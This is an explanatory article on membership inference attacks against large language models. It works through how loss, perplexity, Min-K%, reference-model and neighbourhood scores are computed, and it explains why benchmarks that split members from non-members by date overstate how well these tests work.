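# Membership inference attacks on large language models and why they often fail

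## What is a membership inference attack, and how is its success measured?

A membership inference attack is a procedure for determining whether a particular item was in a machine learning model's training data. The person running it has the item and some access to the model, but cannot see the training data. For a large language model, the item is a text, such as a news article, a chapter of a novel, a patient's record, or an exam question. A text that was in the training data is called a member, any other text is a non-member, and the model is the target model. The word "attack" comes from computer security, but an auditor or a novelist can run the same procedure with no hostile purpose.

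Membership inference attacks predate language models. Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, trace them to genomics, where Homer and colleagues showed that someone who had a person's genome could infer from published statistics whether it was in the underlying database. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, brought the idea to machine learning by attacking classifiers, which sort a record into one of several categories and return a probability for each. They trained "shadow models", imitations of the target whose training data they knew, and then trained another model to distinguish outputs on training records from outputs on new ones. Against models trained on 10,000 retail transactions, the attack's median accuracy was 94% on Google's commercial service and 74% on Amazon's.

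Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, then found that an attack using only the model's error on the record in question did almost as well as a recently published attack, with much less computation. They also proved that the success of one version of this method grows in direct proportion to the gap between the model's average error on new data and its average error on its training data. A large gap means the model overfits, and overfitting is enough for an attacker to infer membership. They showed that it is not necessary, however, by constructing a training procedure that generalises well but still lets an attacker identify the training data.

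People want to know whether a text was in a model's training data for several reasons. The first was privacy. If a model was trained only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a patient's record was in the training data learns the diagnosis. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) adds the study of memorization, copyright violations and test-set contamination. Contamination means that a benchmark's questions were in the training data, so a high score may reflect recall rather than ability. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the attacks themselves, mentions checks on machine unlearning, a family of techniques meant to remove the influence of chosen data from a finished model. If the removal worked, a text that used to look like a member should now look like a non-member.

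### Tokens, loss and perplexity

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that actually occur, one after another, gives the probability of the whole text. That product becomes vanishingly small for a text of any length, so researchers take logarithms and average. The result is the loss:

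loss = −(1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)]

Here n is the number of tokens, and each term is the log-probability of one token given everything before it. A low loss means that the model assigned high probabilities to the text's tokens on average. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss and carries the same information on a more readable scale. If a model gives the four tokens of a text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256, the loss is about 1.39, and the perplexity is exactly 4. This means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step.

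Both numbers depend on more than the text. Hugging Face's guide *Perplexity of fixed-length models* explains that perplexity also depends on how the model's software cuts text into tokens and how much preceding text the model has available at each prediction. In the guide's example, the same version of OpenAI's GPT-2 has a perplexity of 19.44 on a standard test text when the text is split into separate blocks, and 16.44 on the same text when the blocks overlap. Anyone comparing the scores of two texts therefore has to compute them in the same way.

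During pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model acquires its general abilities, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to lower the loss on a very large collection of text. One full pass through the collection is called an epoch. GPT-2 was trained for about 12 epochs on 40 gigabytes of web text, according to *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020). Collections have since become much larger, and Duan and colleagues describe training for about one epoch as standard practice.

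The loss attack treats a low loss on a text as some evidence of membership, because training directly lowers the loss only on members. But nearly any model will have a low loss on a children's rhyme or a standard software licence, and a high loss on a page of serial numbers. The tests for language models differ mainly in how they try to allow for this.

### The membership game

To measure whether a test works, researchers need texts whose status they already know. They set the measurement up as a game, which Yeom and colleagues formalised and which later work on language models has kept in essentials:

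1. Take texts from one source, train the target model on some of them and keep others out.
2. Flip a fair coin. On heads, draw a text at random from the members; on tails, draw one from the non-members.
3. Give the text to the test, along with some access to the target model. The test computes a number, the membership score.
4. Compare the score with a threshold. On one side of it the verdict is "member", on the other "non-member". The test wins the round if the verdict matches the coin.

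Many rounds give a rate of success, and the coin guarantees that blind guessing wins half of them.

The words "from one source" mean that members and non-members must come from the same distribution, so that before training any given text was as likely to turn up in one group as in the other. The coin makes the prior odds even, and the identical distributions make the text equally probable under heads and tails. By Bayes' rule, the odds therefore remain even after reading the text. Only the training data and the model differ between the two cases, and Yeom and colleagues conclude that access to the model is the only way to gain an advantage. In that setting, success above chance is evidence that the model carries information about its training texts.

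A high score is no longer evidence of leakage if the two groups of texts differ in some respect other than membership. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately silly example. If every training text began with the phrase "The quick, brown fox jumps to" and no other text did, a test that checked for the phrase would be right almost every time, even if the model had retained nothing, because the test doesn't use the model. Its score would measure only how the evaluator assembled the two groups. Researchers call a systematic difference like this a distribution shift, and real ones are much harder to spot.

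When the coin lands tails, Yeom and colleagues draw an item from the whole population, so on rare occasions they draw one that is also in the training set. If they excluded such items, a test could exploit the fact that very common items are more likely to have ended up in training, which again is information about the population rather than the model. The drawback of including them is that the test gets no credit for recognising them as members, but they were too rare to matter for Yeom and colleagues' purposes.

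The assumption is easy to satisfy with small classifiers, because the evaluator usually owns the data and can split it at random before training. Evaluators of large language models mostly work with models that someone else has already trained, so they have to find non-members afterwards, and these may not resemble the members.

### Levels of access

The model's owner determines what a test can compute by choosing how much access to give. A person who uses a chatbot through its website gets only generated text. Computing the loss requires the probability of each token in a text that the tester supplies. A tester who has the model's weights can generate text, compute the loss, and inspect or alter the model's internal workings.

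The usual labels for these levels of access are used inconsistently. "White-box" generally means that the tester has access to the weights, and "black-box" means that the tester can only send queries. But Carlini and colleagues called their attack on GPT-2 black-box while assuming that a query could return the probability of any text, which is far more than a chatbot's user gets. Wu and Cao reserve "grey-box" for a tester who can query the model and also has some of its training data.

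Commercial services tend to return less information than the loss attack needs. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an option that returns log-probabilities for the tokens the model generated, plus at most five alternatives at each position. These values describe the model's own answer, so they don't directly give the loss on an existing text such as a novel. Some newer models return even less. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message saying that log-probabilities are not available for reasoning models, while a user in another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, reports getting them with reasoning switched off. On Google's forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* reports that the feature works on Gemini 2.5 Flash but fails on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash. Anthropic's documentation from October 2025 lists requests for log-probabilities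 as "Ignored" in the interface that lets software written for OpenAI's service call Claude models.

Forum posts are weak evidence of a company's policy, and interfaces change. Still, the pattern explains why nearly all careful measurements use open models such as Pythia, a family of fairly small models whose weights and training data are both public. With these models, a tester can compute any score and check whether the attack's guess about membership was right.

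### Counting the errors

Each threshold gives the test a true positive rate, which is the share of members it flags as members, and a false positive rate, which is the share of non-members it wrongly flags. Loosening the threshold raises both rates, so a single pair of rates describes only one setting of the test.

The most common summary over all threshold settings is the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a more member-like score than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. An AUC slightly above 0.5 may be due to sampling noise. Wang and colleagues scored 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members per test and had standard errors of about 0.013, so an AUC of 0.51 from an experiment of that size is indistinguishable from guessing.

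Average accuracy can hide whether an attack reliably identifies anyone. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) compares two hypothetical attacks. Attack A identifies a known 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random on everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time on each person. Both have the same average accuracy, even though attack A completely exposes a few people and attack B is useless against anyone.

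They found the same problem in a real loss attack on an image classifier. The attack's overall accuracy was 60%, but among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where membership should have been most certain, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest loss, it correctly labeled every image a non-member. The attack could therefore confidently identify non-members but not members. When they set the threshold to flag only 0.1% of non-members, it identified no members.

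Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true positive rate at a low, fixed false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. Papers on language models commonly use 1%, which is more lenient. Sample size is one obstacle to using a lower rate. With 1,000 non-members, a false positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to a single misclassified text, so the estimate depends on which text that is.

These rates don't depend on how common members are, but the chance that a flagged text is a member depends heavily on it. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidate texts are members, and a test has a true positive rate of 2.5% at a false positive rate of 1%. (Wang and colleagues measured this pair of rates for one attack on the smallest Pythia model they tried, and it was the best such figure in their benchmark.) On average, the test flags 2.5 of the 100 members and 99 of the 9,900 non-members, so only about 2.5% of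 the flagged texts are members.

The test is better than picking texts at random from the pile, because a flag multiplies the odds that a text is a member by two and a half. But those odds started at 1 to 99, so 97 in 100 accusations are still wrong, which makes them of little use. If half of the 10,000 candidates had been members, as in the coin-flip game, the same test would have flagged 125 members and 50 non-members, and 71% of its accusations would have been right. A success rate from a balanced experiment therefore can't be assumed to carry over to a pile of texts in which members are rare, or in which nobody knows how rare they are.

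For at least half of the accusations in the original pile to be right, the true positive rate would have to be at least 99 times the false positive rate. A test that catches 2.5% of members would therefore have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 4,000 non-members.

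## How do loss, perplexity and Min-K% tests score a text?

Because a low loss may only mean that a text is easy to predict, a membership score has to allow for the text's difficulty. Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*, describe the general approach as a subtraction, which amounts to this:

score(x) = d(x) − loss(x)

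Here x is the text and d(x) is its difficulty, an estimate of the loss it would have if the model had not trained on it. A text whose actual loss is well below that estimate looks like a member. The plain loss test has no such estimate, so it treats every text as equally difficult. Some later tests use a better estimate for d(x). Others work token by token and focus on the tokens where the effect of training is expected to show.

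Sign conventions differ between papers. Duan and colleagues define their score so that a lower value indicates membership, while *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) uses the reverse convention. In the formulas below, a higher score always points towards membership, so some have the opposite sign to the original.

### A ten-token example

Suppose the target model has already processed the words "The mayor", and the text goes on "of the town was Ysolde, who kept ferrets." For simplicity, each word and punctuation mark counts as one token, although real software would probably split a name like Ysolde into several. These are invented probabilities, with their natural logarithms:

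| Token | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| of | 0.9 | −0.11 |
| the | 0.8 | −0.22 |
| town | 0.9 | −0.11 |
| was | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| Ysolde | 0.02 | −3.91 |
| , | 0.7 | −0.36 |
| who | 0.9 | −0.11 |
| kept | 0.6 | −0.51 |
| ferrets | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| . | 0.8 | −0.22 |

The log-probabilities add up to −8.54. Dividing by ten and reversing the sign gives a loss of 0.85, and the exponential of the loss gives a perplexity of 2.35. The loss test's score is −0.85, the negative of the loss, so that a higher score indicates a member. A perplexity test ranks any set of texts in the same order as a loss test, so the two have the same AUC.

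Ysolde alone accounts for 3.91 of the 8.54, or 46% of the loss. If the mayor were called Anna, and the model gave that name a probability of 0.2 while the other nine probabilities stayed the same, the loss would fall from 0.85 to 0.62. If training on the original sentence had made each of its tokens 5% more probable, the loss would have fallen by only 0.05. In this example, the choice of name changes the loss almost five times as much as membership does, and a tester who sees only the loss can't tell whether a low value comes from a more predictable name or from training on the sentence.

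### Compressed size

Carlini and colleagues ran into this problem in their attack on GPT-2. They generated 200,000 passages from the model and searched those with the lowest perplexity for memorized text. They found some, such as a standard software licence, but they also found false alarms, most of which repeated a phrase over and over ("I love you. I love you…"). GPT-2 gives such text a high probability whether or not it was in the training data. It also readily counted from 1 to 100, which doesn't show whether any particular document was in the training data.

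One of their remedies uses zlib, a widely used file-compression program. A compressor shortens a text by replacing repeated strings with references to earlier ones, so a repetitive text shrinks a lot. The score divides the loss by the compressed size:

zlib score(x) = −loss(x) / zlib(x)

If two passages of equal length both have a loss of 0.85, but one compresses to 600 bytes and the other to 60, their scores are −0.0014 and −0.014. The passage that compresses less gets the higher score because its low loss is harder to explain by repetition.

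The correction is crude, however, because zlib detects repetition only within the passage. A famous line of Shakespeare compresses no better than an obscure sentence of the same form. Carlini and colleagues found that the zlib score often picked out text that is common on the web, such as news headlines and licence files. The score also depends on length. The loss is an average per token, but the compressed size is a total, so doubling a text's length at the same loss roughly halves its score. Scores are therefore comparable only between passages of similar length.

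### A reference model

Another language model can give a much better estimate of difficulty than a compressor. The score subtracts the target model's loss from the loss of a reference model:

reference score(x) = loss(x; reference) − loss(x; target)

If the reference model also gives Ysolde a probability of 0.02, the name adds the same amount to both losses and cancels out. Texts that are easy or hard for every model should therefore no longer stand out. The difference between the two losses is the average log ratio of the models' probabilities for each token, so papers also call this a likelihood-ratio test. Carlini and colleagues instead divided one model's loss by the other's. A shared contribution then doesn't cancel, but it still pulls the result towards 1.

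The reference model should be trained on the same kinds of text as the target, but not on the text being tested. If it was trained on much less legal writing than the target, a court judgment will look like a member because the target is better at predicting legal prose. If both models were trained on the judgment, the reference model's loss will also be lower, and subtracting it will remove some or all of the signal. Duan and colleagues point out that developers usually collect whatever text is available on the web, so even independently assembled training sets overlap. A tester who uses an existing model as a reference therefore has no easy way to ensure that it wasn't trained on the text.

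Carlini and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using smaller versions of GPT-2 as references. These had trained on the same data, but they conjectured that a small model would have less capacity to memorize rare passages. In their experiment, using the small models as references found more random-looking strings, such as unique identifiers, than using zlib. Other attacks train many reference models, some with the text and some without it, which takes much more computation.

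Mattern and colleagues objected to relying on similar data. In medicine, for example, the records needed to train a good reference model often can't be published. They proposed comparing the text with altered copies of itself instead.

### Slightly altered copies

The neighbourhood test makes m copies of a text, each with a small change, and computes the target model's loss on each of them:

neighbourhood score(x) = average loss of the m copies − loss(x)

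A good altered copy has nearly the same meaning, grammar and difficulty as the original, but was not in the training data. If the copies have about the same loss as the original, the text looks like a non-member. If the original has a clearly lower loss, Mattern and colleagues take that as a sign that the model was trained on this exact wording.

They made the copies with BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words. If a word is simply blanked out, BERT might choose a replacement that fits the sentence but reverses its meaning, such as "bad" for "great" in "The movie was great". They therefore left the original word in place and randomly erased much of its internal representation, so that BERT still had partial information about it. They then excluded the original word from the possible replacements, rescaled the remaining probabilities, and ranked the replacements by probability. In their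 main setup they kept the 100 highest-ranked copies, each with one word changed. They rejected full paraphrases because a paraphrase also changes the sentence structure, and therefore how difficult the text is.

Suppose one copy of the ferret sentence replaces "town" (probability 0.9) with "village" (0.04), and another replaces "ferrets" (0.1) with "rabbits" (0.2). If the other tokens keep their probabilities, the copies have losses of 1.17 and 0.78, which average 0.97. Subtracting the original's loss of 0.85 gives a score of 0.12. Ysolde appears in the original and both copies, so her name no longer affects the result.

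But the score of 0.12 comes entirely from the "village" copy, and "town" may have been so probable there only because "mayor of the town" is a familiar phrase. Careful writers choose words that fit, so a random substitute will often fit a little less well, even in a text outside the training data. The test therefore needs a threshold above zero, and the right threshold may depend on how formulaic the writing is. Shi and colleagues note that the method is identical to DetectGPT, other researchers' method for detecting machine-written text. A model tends to generate passages that it assigns a higher probability than close variants of them, so a high neighbourhood score could also mean that the target model, or a similar one, wrote the passage.

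Carlini and colleagues had already tried a simpler alteration, putting the whole text in lower case. Their score compares the text's perplexity before and after the change. A model that has memorized a headline with its capitals, or an error log with words in upper case, should have much higher perplexity on the lower-case version. The test helps little with ordinary prose, where few letters change.

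In another test, they computed the perplexity of every stretch of 50 consecutive tokens and kept the lowest value, which comes from the stretch that the model predicts best. This is useful when a text contains one memorized passage among new material, since an average over the whole text would hide it. The best-known test for pretraining data instead uses the tokens that the model predicts worst.

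### Min-K% Prob

Shi and colleagues start from a simple hypothesis. An unseen text is likely to contain a few words to which the model gives very low probabilities, whereas training on a text should have made such outliers less common. Their test, Min-K% Prob, sorts the tokens by probability, keeps the lowest k%, and averages their log-probabilities:

Min-K%(x) = (1/|S|) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), summed over the tokens in S

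S is the set of the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, and |S| is their number. At k = 100 the set contains every token and the score is the loss with its sign reversed. Shi and colleagues tried values of k from 10 to 50 on separate validation data with a LLaMA model, found that 20 worked best, and used it for all their experiments. Like the loss test, the test uses only the probabilities of the tokens that occur in the text, so it needs no second model and no knowledge of the training data.

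The ferret sentence has ten tokens, so the Min-20% test uses only the two least likely, "Ysolde" and "ferrets". Their log-probabilities are −3.91 and −2.30, which average to a score of −3.11. The test leaves out the other eight tokens, which average −0.29. This makes some sense because nearly any model will predict "of" and "the" well, so their probabilities provide little evidence of membership and mainly dilute the average.

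Training can also be expected to affect improbable tokens more. *Gap-K%* (Kwak and Kim, 2026) goes through the standard formula for a training step. The model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities. The pressure to raise the correct token's raw score is proportional to one minus its probability. That is 0.1 for "of", which has a probability of 0.9, and 0.98 for "Ysolde", which has a probability of 0.02. One training step on the sentence therefore pushes almost ten times as hard on the name. How far the probability moves also depends on the rest of the network and on later training.

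Suppose training has doubled the probability of Ysolde, from 0.02 to 0.04, and changed nothing else. The loss falls by 0.07, but the Min-20% score rises by 0.35, five times as much, because it averages over two tokens rather than ten. Without that training, replacing Ysolde with Anna raises the Min-20% score from −3.11 to −1.96, a change of 1.15, which is also five times the change in the loss. Min-K% magnifies both effects, so it improves on the loss only if training affects the improbable tokens more than the ordinary variety of names, numbers and technical terms does.

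The rare name accounts for 63% of this score, an even larger share than it has of the loss. In a 32-token passage, a 20% selection contains only about six tokens, so two unusual surnames could easily determine the result. Each name has less effect in a longer passage, but a page of local history still contains many more unusual names than a page of advice on sleep.

A score of −3.11 also means nothing without a threshold to compare it with. For their study of books, Shi and colleagues chose the threshold that most accurately classified passages from two groups: 50 books that ChatGPT was known to have memorized and 50 books first published in 2023. This threshold works for other books only if factors other than membership affect their passages' scores in a similar way.

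### Comparing each token with its alternatives

Min-K% treats a token probability of 0.02 the same in every context, although its meaning depends on the alternatives. Where any of a hundred names would fit, 0.02 may be the highest probability the model gives to any token, but in the middle of a fixed phrase it means that the model gave a different token a much higher probability.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, address this by standardising each token's log-probability against the model's whole next-token distribution:

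zₜ = (log p(xₜ) − μₜ) / σₜ

The probability of xₜ depends on the preceding tokens, as before. μₜ and σₜ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability at that position, taken over the whole vocabulary with each token weighted by its probability. μₜ therefore mainly reflects high-probability tokens. z is positive when the actual token was more probable than a typical draw from the model's prediction, and negative when it was less probable. The test then averages the lowest k% of the z values, as Min-K% does with the log-probabilities.

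Zhang, Sun and colleagues illustrate the difference with two predictions over a vocabulary of ten tokens, both of which give the actual token a probability of 0.2. In the first, 0.2 is the highest probability, while in the second another token has a much higher one. For example, if the other nine tokens in the first prediction share the remaining 0.8 equally, z is 2.0. If one other token in the second has 0.72 and the remaining eight have 0.01 each, z is −0.57. Min-K% scores the actual token by its log-probability, which is −1.61 in both cases.

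The scoring of the ferret sentence changes too. Suppose that at the position of "Ysolde" the model gives ten names a probability of 0.05 each and 25 others, including "Ysolde", 0.02 each. The z of "Ysolde" is then −1.0. Suppose also that after "who kept" the model gives "bees" 0.9 and "ferrets" 0.1. The z of "ferrets" is then −3.0. "Ysolde" had the lowest log-probability in the sentence, but "ferrets" now counts as the greater anomaly because the model strongly favored another word at that position.

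Zhang, Sun and colleagues base the score on an argument about continuous data. They use a known mathematical connection to argue that training by maximum likelihood tends to put training examples at or near local peaks of the learned distribution, so that a small change to any one input value makes the example less probable. They checked this on an image generator by altering single pixels in some of its training images. A token can't be changed slightly, so for text they treat a peak as a token that is more probable than its alternatives. This extension to text is a plausible analogy, but the mathematics doesn't prove it for language models. They acknowledge in a footnote that rare training texts that are hard to learn may be a problem for every method.

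Min-K%++ requires no additional run of the model, since the model already computes the whole distribution, but the tester must have access to that distribution. If a service returns the probabilities of only five alternatives at each position, the tester cannot calculate μₜ or σₜ exactly.

Kwak and Kim's Gap-K% replaces the average with the model's first choice:

gₜ = (log p(xₜ) − highest log-probability at that position) / σₜ

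The value is zero if the actual token was the model's most probable token and negative otherwise. A training step pushes each wrong token down in proportion to its probability, so a wrong token that the model ranked first is pushed down the most. Training on a text should therefore shrink the gap between the model's most probable token and the actual one. Kwak and Kim want the score to distinguish confident mistakes, where the model puts most of its probability on a wrong token, from cases where the model was uncertain.

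Dividing by σₜ works against this in some cases. In the ferret sentence, z is −1.0 for Ysolde and −3.0 for "ferrets", while g is −2.0 and −3.3. The extra penalty is therefore 1.0 for the uncertain case but only 0.3 for the confident mistake, because a very confident prediction pulls the average log-probability close to that of the first choice. If the first choice has a probability of 0.9, the extra penalty can't exceed one third, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Kwak and Kim show an example with eight tokens where the penalty works as they intend, so the effect depends on the shape of the distribution.

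Gap-K%'s other addition, which is easier to defend, is to average the values of g over a sliding window of neighbouring tokens before selecting the lowest k%. Models memorize phrases and sentences rather than isolated words, and the window gives more weight to a run of poor predictions than to a single one. An unexpected name in an otherwise well-predicted sentence has much less influence on the score because its value is averaged with those of its neighbours.

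Researchers still use the older scores as baselines. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) develops a score from a concept in statistical physics and reports it alongside perplexity, a reference-model score, Min-K% and Min-K%++.

### Comparing each token with its general frequency

Common words cause the opposite problem to Ysolde. Models give them high probabilities, so an unseen text made up of common words can look like a member. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a made-up example in which an unseen text with plain words such as "boys" and "great" has a Min-K% score of −0.88, while a training text with words such as "erudite" and "conundrum" scores −2.94. The test therefore ranks the two texts the wrong way round.

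Their method, DC-PDD, borrows an idea from search engines. A word that is frequent in a document but rare in the collection as a whole reveals more about the document than a word that is frequent everywhere. DC-PDD replaces the frequency in the document with the probability that the target model gives to the token:

αᵢ = −p(xᵢ; model) × log p(xᵢ; corpus)

The second factor is the token's share of all tokens in a large public corpus, which stands in for the unknown training data. For English, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues used about 15 gigabytes of C4, a collection of web pages. They added one to every count because a token absent from the corpus would otherwise have a frequency of zero, whose logarithm is undefined.

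If "the" makes up 5% of the corpus and the model gives it a probability of 0.8, it contributes 0.8 × −ln(0.05) = 0.8 × 3.0 = 2.4 to the score. If "Ysolde" makes up one token in 100 million and the model gives it a probability of 0.02, it contributes 0.02 × 18.4 = 0.37. At a probability of 0.6, it would have contributed 11. A rare word is therefore strong evidence of membership when the model predicts it with confidence, but adds little when the model fails to predict it. Under Min-K%, a rare word that the model failed to predict would have lowered the whole score.

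DC-PDD's final score is the average of α over the first occurrence of each token in the text. It leaves out repeats because a token that has already appeared is easy to predict the next time. It also caps each α at a maximum, a, so that a few tokens don't dominate the average.

The choice of cap affects what the test measures. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues set it to 10 for one benchmark and to 0.01 for the other two. At 0.01, with natural logarithms, "the" reaches the cap when the model gives it a probability above about one in 300, and "Ysolde" reaches it above about one in 1,800. All ten tokens of the ferret sentence reach the cap, so the sentence gets the highest possible score. With a cap this low, a text loses points only for tokens to which the model gave an extremely low probability, which makes the test much more like a search for outliers again.

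### Comparing the text with and without a prefix

The tests so far measure how well the model predicts a text, and then correct the result for difficulty. ReCaLL, which Xie, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *RECALL*, introduced, measures how much the prediction changes when other material comes first. The tester needs a few texts that were certainly not in the training data, such as articles published after the model's release, and joins them into a prefix P. The model then processes the text x once alone and once after the prefix:

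ReCaLL(x) = log p(x | P) / log p(x)

Both logarithms are negative, so the ratio is above 1 if the prefix makes the text less probable and below 1 if it makes it more probable. If the ferret sentence's logarithm falls from −8.54 alone to −9.20 after the prefix, its score is 1.08. If it rises to −8.10, the score is 0.95. Xie and colleagues observed that unseen prefixes lowered the likelihood of members more than that of non-members, so a higher ratio suggests membership.

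A tentative explanation draws on other research suggesting that examples in a model's context have an effect similar to a small amount of further training. On this view, an unfamiliar prefix shifts the model's predictions away from what it has memorized. This would lower the probability of members more than that of non-members, because only members benefit from memorization.

But the ratio can also differ for a simpler reason. A language model uses its context, so a passage about a recent election will usually be easier to predict after other passages about recent elections. If the prefix resembles the non-members in date, subject or style, it will improve the model's predictions of the non-members more than of the members, and the non-members' ratios will be lower even if the model has memorized nothing. Xie and colleagues took their candidate prefixes from the same benchmark as the test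 texts, though they excluded those candidates from the evaluation, so it matters whether the benchmark's members and non-members differ in anything besides membership.

The paper used the same prefix for every text, and the prefix contained one to twelve passages. It also tested choosing a separate prefix for each text. Prefixes similar to the text worked best in that test, but the single fixed prefix worked better still. The paper suggests this is because each prefix shifts the scores by a different amount, so no single threshold suits them all.

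The loss, Min-K% and Min-K%++ ignore the order of a text's token-level values, but a token's position affects how strongly a high probability suggests training. When a contract names the same company for the tenth time, the model can copy the name from earlier pages, so a high probability there is poor evidence of training. A high probability is much better evidence when the name first appears, after words that give no clue to it. DC-PDD partly addresses this by ignoring repeated tokens. Context-aware tests such as CAMIA (2025) go further by using the sequence of token losses, not just their average.

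### Tests that use only generated text

All of these scores need token probabilities, which the user of a chatbot doesn't have. The user can still give the model the beginning of a text and compare its continuation with the real one.

Waiting for an exact match is impractical in most cases. If the model has reached "The mayor of the town was", the probability that it goes on with exactly "Ysolde, who kept ferrets." is the product of the last six probabilities in the example, or about 0.0006. On average, the tester would see the real ending once in some 1,650 attempts. Partial matches are far more common, and tests based on n-gram coverage, a method from 2025, make use of them. The tester collects several continuations and counts how many of the short word sequences in the real ending also occur in the generated ones:

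coverage = n-token sequences of the real ending found in the continuation / all n-token sequences of the real ending

The real ending has six tokens, so it has five sequences of two tokens. The continuation "Anna, who kept bees." contains two of them, the comma followed by "who", and "who kept", so its coverage is 40%. "Ysolde, who kept goats." has 60% coverage. The tester can then score the text by taking the average or the best coverage across many continuations.

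Coverage has the same weakness as the loss, because a formulaic text will score well even if it wasn't in the training data. The first continuation's 40% comes from stock phrasing that any fluent model would produce. Longer sequences reduce the problem, and with sequences of five tokens, both continuations have a coverage of zero. But a threshold strict enough to exclude chance matches will also miss members that the model has only partly memorized.

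A tester could also estimate the missing probabilities by sampling: give the model the true text up to some point, request the next token many times, and count how often the right one appears. In 1,000 requests, "Ysolde" should appear about 20 times, give or take four or five, which is a usable estimate of 0.02. But doing this for all ten tokens takes 10,000 requests, and a token with a probability of 0.0001 will most likely not appear in its 1,000. The estimates are therefore worst for the improbable tokens, which are the only ones Min-K% uses.

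The service's settings also affect the result. Carlini and colleagues explain that a common way to generate text is to set the probability of every token outside the top few to zero before choosing one. They kept the 40 most probable tokens. If "Ysolde" ranked 41st, it would never appear in the output, however many times the tester asked.

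## Why did the first reported results look so good?

Finding non-members for a finished language model is hard when its developer hasn't published the training data, since any page that was on the web before training could be in that data. In 2023, Shi and colleagues used old articles as members and articles about events that happened after the model's training ended as non-members, since the model can't have trained on those. Tests scored well on the resulting benchmarks, which many later papers adopted. But dividing texts by date makes the two groups differ in ways unrelated to the model's training.

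### Benchmarks divided by date

The first benchmark, WikiMIA, consists of Wikipedia pages about events. Shi and colleagues collected event pages created after 1 January 2023 and discarded those without much running text, such as pages titled "List of ...". The remaining 394 pages became the non-members. As members, they drew 394 event pages at random from those created before 2017, because the developers of LLaMA, OPT, GPT-NeoX and many other models had included Wikipedia in their training data. They cut the pages to 32, 64, 128 or 256 tokens and reported results for each length separately. They also had ChatGPT paraphrase each text to make a second version.

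On WikiMIA, Min-K% had an average AUC of 0.72 across five models and both versions of the texts, compared with 0.67 for the loss test. The AUC rose with model size and text length. Shi and colleagues attributed both trends to memorization, because larger models can memorize more and longer texts contain more memorized material.

The second benchmark, which later papers call BookMIA, contains 100 excerpts of 512 words from each of 100 books. ChatGPT had memorized 50 of these books, and the other 50 were first published in 2023. On GPT-3, a closed model from OpenAI, Min-K% separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.88. Shi and colleagues used these books to set their threshold, then applied it to excerpts from 100 copyrighted books in Books3, part of a public training set. For nearly 90% of the Books3 books, the test flagged more than half of the excerpts. Shi and colleagues called this strong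 evidence that GPT-3 had trained on copyrighted books from Books3.

Benchmarks of this kind have several advantages. Their non-member labels are about as certain as such labels can be. The same texts work for any model trained on Wikipedia in the right period, and researchers can update the benchmark for newer models because editors keep writing new articles. Researchers can also evaluate tests on closed models, whose training data outsiders can't inspect. The member labels are less certain because they assume that developers trained on Wikipedia, as they usually do, but that assumption is fairly safe.

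Besides correct labels, the membership game requires members and non-members to come from the same distribution, but WikiMIA's two groups are at least six years apart.

A date can directly affect a membership score. Suppose a model trained on text up to 2020 gives the year "2014" a probability of 0.03 in one article, and "2023" a probability of 0.001 in another. The natural logarithms are −3.5 and −6.9. In a 32-token excerpt, Min-K% averages the log probabilities of only six tokens, so this one token lowers the newer article's score by about 0.57 compared with the older one's. The names of new politicians, products and diseases have the same effect. This difference can appear even if the model wasn't trained on the older article, as long as it was trained on other text from the same years.

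Clues to an excerpt's date could also explain the trends that Shi and colleagues found. A longer excerpt contains more memorized text, but also more of these clues. Paraphrasing hardly changed the results. Min-K%'s AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.66 on one Pythia model and stayed at 0.74 on the largest LLaMA. This is easier to explain if the test depends on what the articles are about than if it depends on the model's memory of exact wording.

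### Changing only the non-members

Duan and colleagues tested the effect of dates directly. They targeted the 12-billion-parameter Pythia-dedup model, which was trained on a public text collection called the Pile with duplicate documents removed. The Pile's builders had set aside a random part of the collection, so researchers have non-members from the same sources and years as the members.

Duan and colleagues first compared Wikipedia articles from the training data with held-out Wikipedia articles. They then replaced the held-out articles with ones created between August 2023 and January 2024. The training articles still came from the Pile's copy of Wikipedia, which dates from before March 2020.

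| Test | AUC with held-out articles | AUC with articles from August 2023 on |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| Min-K% | 0.517 | 0.719 |
| zlib | 0.524 | 0.607 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.520 | 0.626 |
| Reference model | 0.579 | 0.796 |

The model and what it retained of its training articles are the same in both columns, so the large increase comes from the choice of non-members. With the newer articles as non-members, Min-K% reaches almost exactly the average AUC that Shi and colleagues reported on WikiMIA, although they tested a different set of models.

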